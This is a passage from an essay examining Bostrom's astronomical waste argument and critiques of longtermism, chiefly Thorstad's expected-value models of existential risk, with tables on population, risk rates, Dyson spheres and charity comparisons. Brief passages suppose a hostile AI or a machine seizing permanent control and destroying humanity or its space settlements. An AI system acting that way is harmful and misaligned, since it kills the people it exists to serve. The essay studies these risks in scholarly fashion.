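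It is also unclear what counts as one life. Bostrom counts lives of a hundred years, but emulated people could live for a million years, pause, or copy themselves. If two computers run the same emulation step for step, it isn't obvious whether there is one person or two. Newberry counts "human-life-equivalents" and explicitly assumes that this unit will keep its moral meaning over cosmological timescales. If the rate for converting emulated lives into these units were wrong by a factor of a million, the estimate would lose only six zeros and the argument wouldn't weaken much. It would be a much bigger problem if no such rate existed, because there would be no number to multiply.

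### Would their lives be good?

In 2003 Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, because most people think present lives are and a civilization able to settle space could surely manage the same. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) challenges this assumption, citing evidence that forecasts quickly become unreliable. In Philip Tetlock's studies, for example, the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. The paper argues that if nobody can foresee what society will be like in a million years, good and bad futures may deserve equal probability, and the expected value of the future falls from 10^28 lives to zero. Preventing extinction would then be worth roughly the lives of the people the catastrophe would kill, and some global health charities would do more good per dollar.

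That result requires an exact balance. If good futures were one part in a million more likely than equally bad ones, 10^28 lives would still yield the equivalent of 10^22 good ones in expectation. But if bad futures were slightly more likely, the same argument would imply that human survival is astronomically harmful. The paper calls total ignorance only possibly plausible and defends partial ignorance with more confidence.

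Greaves and MacAskill answer that longtermists can do more than prevent extinction. If a machine or a dictator backed by machines took permanent control, an enormous population might still exist, and work done now could improve those people's lives. That work would be worth doing even if the future were bad on balance. Greaves and MacAskill thus defend longtermism by giving up the claim that survival always matters most, and their reply is consistent with Bostrom's remark about tears of joy.

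### Are more good lives always better?

The argument assumes that creating a happy person does good in the same way as helping one who already exists. People with person-affecting views disagree. They think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born aren't around to be worse off. According to the 80,000 Hours interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, the related idea that existing can't be good for a person implies that nobody would have particular reason for concern if people stopped having children and humanity gradually died out.

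Sudden extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, or 2.4×10^11 years in total. He considered that loss comparable to poverty and disease, very important but not overwhelmingly so. He added that existing people might themselves benefit from settling the stars if new technology let them live long enough to get there. They would then have a reason to want that technology soon, but would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

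Bostrom returns to this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which sets future generations aside and asks when superintelligence would be best for people already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. In many of his models, existing people should accept a high probability of catastrophe to get superintelligence. He often finds it best to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The 2003 paper advised utilitarians to put safety far ahead of speed, and the advice differs almost entirely because that paper also counted future generations.

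Others accept that new lives have value but deny that the total value grows in proportion to the number of lives. For example, if the value of a population grew with the logarithm of its size, 10^58 lives would be worth only about four times as much as 10^14. Bostrom replies that the argument works as long as one significant part of what is good grows with the number of lives, even if another part, such as diversity, levels off.

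Discounting the future weakens the argument more. At 1% a year, well-being ten thousand years from now counts for about 10^-43 as much as well-being today. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold under some discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists only 38% rejected it.

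Philosophers also disagree about whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism conflicts with views that restrict adding up benefits this way. A donation that slightly reduces existential risk gives each possible future person only a minute chance of benefiting, while bednets save children who would otherwise die. Greaves and MacAskill answer that voting and cutting carbon emissions also give each beneficiary very little, yet people sometimes have a duty to do them. They grant that their examples don't involve abandoning many identified people whom one could have saved, the case that matters most to Heikkinen's side. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects another step in the argument, the principle that when enough value is at stake,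 people ought simply to do whatever is best.

### Should tiny chances decide?

Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Critics call it fanaticism to prefer such gambles however small the chance becomes. Greaves and MacAskill count this objection among the most plausible ways their case could fail.

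Their main reply uses a result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It concerns a series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit, where each later gamble has 99% of the previous one's chance of winning and a prize ten times as large. Taking each step looks sensible, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is one in a trillion. Someone who accepts every step, and ranks options consistently, must prefer that last gamble to the certain benefit. To avoid this, they have to refuse some step no matter how large the next prize is. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to extreme caution in other cases. So everyone has to accept something that looks wrong, and fanaticism isn't clearly the worse choice.

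Someone who follows expected value this far may also find it hard to stop at 10^58. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that there may be far larger universes than this one, and that a civilization here might be able to influence them, for instance if it lives in a simulation run by someone in a larger universe. By the same reasoning that puts Bostrom's 10^58 lives ahead of malaria prevention, even a minute chance of affecting a universe that could hold vastly more lives would outweigh the whole cosmic endowment, although that larger number is more speculative than Bostrom's.

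Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities have to be tiny. They estimate that if society spent $1 billion well, it would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, without being thought fanatical. The argument is weaker for a donor who gives $10,000, because a proportional share of the effect is only a 1 in 10 billion chance, and few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small.

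## Thorstad's case that the stakes are inflated, and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the claims that other critics of the argument reject, including that it is good to create happy people, that the value of a population grows in proportion to its size, and that people should maximize expected value. He disputes how the argument calculates the value of acting now from the size of a huge possible future. Thorstad, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he wrote the papers below, argues that the case for reducing existential risk usually gets weaker as the risk gets higher.

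### The Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad starts from a model that an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same probability of extinction, r, which is the period risk. Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1−r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

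v[(1−r) + (1−r)^2 + (1−r)^3 + …] = v(1−r)/r

If r is 20%, roughly the figure many people worried about existential risk believe, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999 such centuries.

If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which is v for the century itself plus v(1−r)/r for everything afterwards. The action's expected value is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

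So eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth one century of human life, however dangerous the century is. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, because a higher risk means there is more to prevent but less of a future to save. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less to a pessimist, since cutting the risk by 0.1 points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Even an action that lowered the risk from 20% to 18% in every century from now on would add only five-ninths of the value of one century.

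### Letting the future grow

A constant v is unfair to anyone who expects humanity to settle space, so Thorstad also lets the value of a century grow. With linear growth, the Nth century is worth N times as much as this one, and the action is worth fv/r. With quadratic growth, it is worth N^2 times as much, and the action is worth fv(2−r)/r^2. An appendix adds cubic growth, which fits a civilization expanding in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, in multiples of v.

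| Growth | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5×10^6 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 7.5×10^7 | 7.5×10^10 |

The faster the growth, the more a higher estimate of the risk reduces the action's value. With cubic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value the action about a billion times less than someone who puts it at 0.02%.

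Exponential growth is an exception, because the sum becomes infinite once growth outpaces risk. If the risk is 20% a century, growth of only 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year, is enough. Thorstad answers that no such growth can last. If income per person rose by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

Thorstad is right about growth without end, but a single jump in population could be enough. At Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10^19 times as many lives per century as an Earth of ten billion people. Cubic growth would take about two million centuries to multiply the population that much, while a civilization that built a Dyson sphere might do it in a few centuries. A report by Muñoz Morán for the research group Rethink Priorities extends the model with more varied kinds of growth and with risks that change over time.

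### Why the argument needs a time of perils

Thorstad thinks pessimists have one good way out, the time of perils hypothesis. It goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who suggested that civilizations become able to destroy themselves before they learn to control that power. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries and a safe future afterwards is worth V. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds about

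f × r × (1−r)^(N−1) × V

plus a small amount, never more than fv, for the dangerous centuries themselves. With r at 20%, f at 10% and a later risk of 0.1% a century, the action is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for the first case, but his formula and table give 16.) The dangerous period therefore has to be short, and the later risk has to be very low.

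Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, not just its own citizens, the number of people it cares about would grow only twentyfold, and Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's model, people who get richer gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids from Earth could steer one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend optimally,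 although each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety.

Ord puts this century's existential risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 and the total at 1 in 6. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Thorstad sees little reason to think it would stop a hostile machine or an engineered disease within the Solar System.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every risk. This leaves a large gap in his case against Bostrom, because Box 7 is in a chapter about such an authority.

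### A small change in cumulative risk

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a 2023 working paper later published in the journal *Ethics*, applies the same reasoning to particular estimates. One is Bostrom's 2013 claim that if 10^16 lives are possible on Earth over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by 10^-8 is worth 10^8 lives.

That multiplication works only for cumulative risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe during the whole billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving them all, (1−r)^10,000,000 has to equal 10^-8, where r is the risk per century. This makes r about 1.8×10^-6 (the working paper gives 1.6×10^-6), which is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today also have little influence over the risk in most of those centuries.

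Whether Bostrom made a mistake depends on what happens after this century. If humanity would then have a 10% chance of lasting safety, cutting this century's risk by 10^-7 would cut the cumulative risk by 10^-8. Bostrom multiplies correctly but does not state his assumption about later centuries. A commenter in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, a forum discussion of the paper, similarly complained that Thorstad disputes assumptions about risk and population without finding an error in the moral mathematics.

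### The risks that remain

Thorstad next criticizes an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what it costs to prevent biological catastrophes. They suppose that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, and that 10^16 years of human life are at stake. If a biological catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each century, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents. But people saved from a pandemic can still die in some other catastrophe. Assuming a total risk of catastrophe of 20% a century, Thorstad gets $50 per year of life. If the spending reduces the danger only in this century, the cost rises to $250. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

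He also recalculates several well-known estimates of the future population, allowing for background risk.

| Future | Original estimate | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4×10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 4×10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4×10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4×10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

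At these risk levels, humanity probably won't last as long as a region could stay inhabited, so that limit hardly matters. Each new figure is the number of lives per century multiplied by (1−r)/r. The figures in the bottom two rows are on the high side, because they are calculated as if the Solar System or the galaxy were full from the first century onwards.

### How many people there will be

All these estimates assume a population near carrying capacity, but most projections show the world's population peaking this century and then shrinking. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears extended the trend, assuming that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, and found that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no existential risk. At 1.8 births, the total is still only about 30 billion.

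Groups that have many children might eventually outgrow the rest and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children don't reliably inherit their parents' preference for large families. He admits that such long projections are uncertain, but thinks it would take much more than a recovery in fertility to fill the Earth, let alone the galaxy.

Thorstad then tries a far more optimistic model from Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which compares preventing extinction with improving people's lives soon. In one version, humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending a million dollars on preventing extinction then does more good than spending it on global health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony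 takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to a star five light years away. This slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden use population models to argue that smaller catastrophes might matter nearly as much as extinction, in proportion to the people they kill. If a war destroyed half the world's people and half its factories, each survivor would have as much equipment as before, and so in standard models about as much reason to have children. The population could then stay forever at half the size it would otherwise have been. This argument weakens the case for putting extinction first, but it doesn't make the future any less valuable.

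None of this has much bearing on Bostrom's 10^58, because those are emulated lives and Thorstad leaves digital lives out of his section on population. Fertility trends don't apply to minds that can copy themselves. Thorstad later grants that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer to carrying capacity than humans would.

### One Dyson sphere at constant risk

Thorstad doesn't apply his method to Box 7, but the calculation is short. At Bostrom's figures, one Dyson sphere supports 10^29 emulated lives a century. If humanity builds its first sphere after T centuries and never builds another, the expected number of lives is

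10^29 × (1−r)^T × (1−r)/r

| First sphere after | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 4×10^28 | 9×10^30 | 10^32 |
| 100 centuries | 8×10^19 | 4×10^30 | 9×10^31 |
| 1,000 centuries | effectively none | 4×10^26 | 4×10^31 |

These figures assume that humanity will build the sphere if it survives, so anyone who doubts that would need to scale them down. They still show a weakness in Thorstad's case. With a constant risk of 20% per century and no time of perils, building the sphere within ten centuries leaves 4×10^28 expected lives. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would then add about 10^16 expected lives. Early construction is crucial when risk is this high, because every ten centuries of delay reduces the expected lives by almost a factor of ten.

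The full 10^58 lives depend on humanity lasting through Bostrom's 32 billion years of starlight. To have an even chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep its extinction risk constant at about two in a billion per century.

### Risks that happen once

All of these calculations assume that the risk of extinction recurs every century. Matthew Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that some of the largest risks don't recur in this way. An asteroid can strike in any century, but humanity might face the danger of building superintelligence only once. If humanity survives it, or if superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that danger may not return. A benevolent superintelligence might also remove the other risks.

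Rendall adds that nobody knows the true level of risk, and that this uncertainty raises the odds of a long future. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true risk is at least ten times lower. At 0.01% a year, the chance of survival is 37%. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average the two chances and expect about 18%. A constant risk of about 0.017% a year would give the same chance, which is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. Over long periods, nearly all of the expected future comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

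Rendall would give a 5 or 10% probability that something will permanently secure humanity's survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he called the figure a subjective judgement.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall also defends the idea that spreading out would make humanity safer. Distance makes war difficult and gives people less to fight about. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from everyone else and would cut off communication, so a hostile AI couldn't reach them by radio. Only a few such settlements would have to survive for the future to be large.

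How much space settlement would reduce the risk of extinction depends on how closely the settlements' fates are linked. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing them all in that century would be about one in ten million. But if just a thousandth of each settlement's risk came from a disaster that would destroy them all, the chance would be about 2,000 times higher. Rendall thinks that a hostile AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlements, and that distance would favour the defenders. A commenter replied that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do so throughout the Solar System, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in ten years. Thorstad accepts that settlements light years apart might be safe from one another, but he expects it to take many millennia to establish them,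 which is too long to support the claim that the time of perils will be short.

### The asteroid survey

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the far future should decide fewer choices than longtermists suppose, partly because the effects of most actions fade or cannot be predicted. He makes an exception for the US programme that has tracked large asteroids since the 1990s. In 2025 the economist Philip Trammell objected that earlier work had already answered this argument. He replied that one exception is enough for anyone deciding where to donate, because donors can always give to asteroid monitoring. Greaves and MacAskill had argued that this does more good in the long run than the best global health charity does in the short run.

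The exception is less secure than either of them assumes. Thorstad estimates that the asteroid survey cost $7 for each future life saved, even if only 10^13 people are still to come. He assumes one large impact every 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction, and a cost of $70 million. Those inputs give about $42,000 per life, so he seems to have left the chance of an impact out of his calculation. At that price, bednets would have saved more lives per dollar. With 10^16 future lives, the survey easily beats bednets, at about $42 per life. The asteroid case therefore also depends on how many future people to expect, which Thorstad's other papers dispute.

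### How much credence a vast future deserves

Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow even if these doubts are reasonable. He argues that a 1% chance of enormous stakes already makes the expected stakes enormous, so a critic has to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

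Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger, puts numbers to the same reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity reaches it if saved from one catastrophe. Together these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable. Even with that reduction, if Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, a cut in risk of 10^-20 is worth 10^26 lives. He adds that a doomed civilization could create vast numbers of happy digital minds before it died, as the early Dyson sphere illustrates.

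Thorstad responded in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*, which calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. He writes that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils is more plausible, but the version that supports the largest estimates requires risk to be very high now, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad thinks it isn't obvious that this combination of strong claims deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15.

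Thorstad also objects to how often longtermists respond to doubts by conceding a few orders of magnitude. Their case could survive that loss over the time of perils alone, but they make the same concession about population, ethics and acting on tiny probabilities, and the losses multiply. He calls his strategy "shedding zeroes".

Chappell replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than a time of perils. He is right that calling a claim "probably false" isn't enough to defeat an expected-value argument. But Thorstad is right that a small probability needs evidence as much as a large one does, and 1% is a generous starting point for a claim about the next billion years.

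On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, while the same money spent on bednets saves 250,000 people, so the two do equal good if averting the catastrophe is worth 2.5×10^10 expected lives. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and the first Dyson sphere is 10 centuries away, AI safety does more good than bednets when the chance that a surviving humanity builds the sphere is above about 6×10^-19. If the sphere is 100 centuries away, the threshold rises to 3×10^-10.

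A sceptic who gave the sphere a probability of 10^-15 would therefore still have to prefer AI safety in the first case, but could choose bednets in the second. In the first case, however, the donor would be acting on a combined chance of about 10^-20. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed ignoring any chance below 5×10^-16, and anyone who follows this rule would buy the bednets in both cases.
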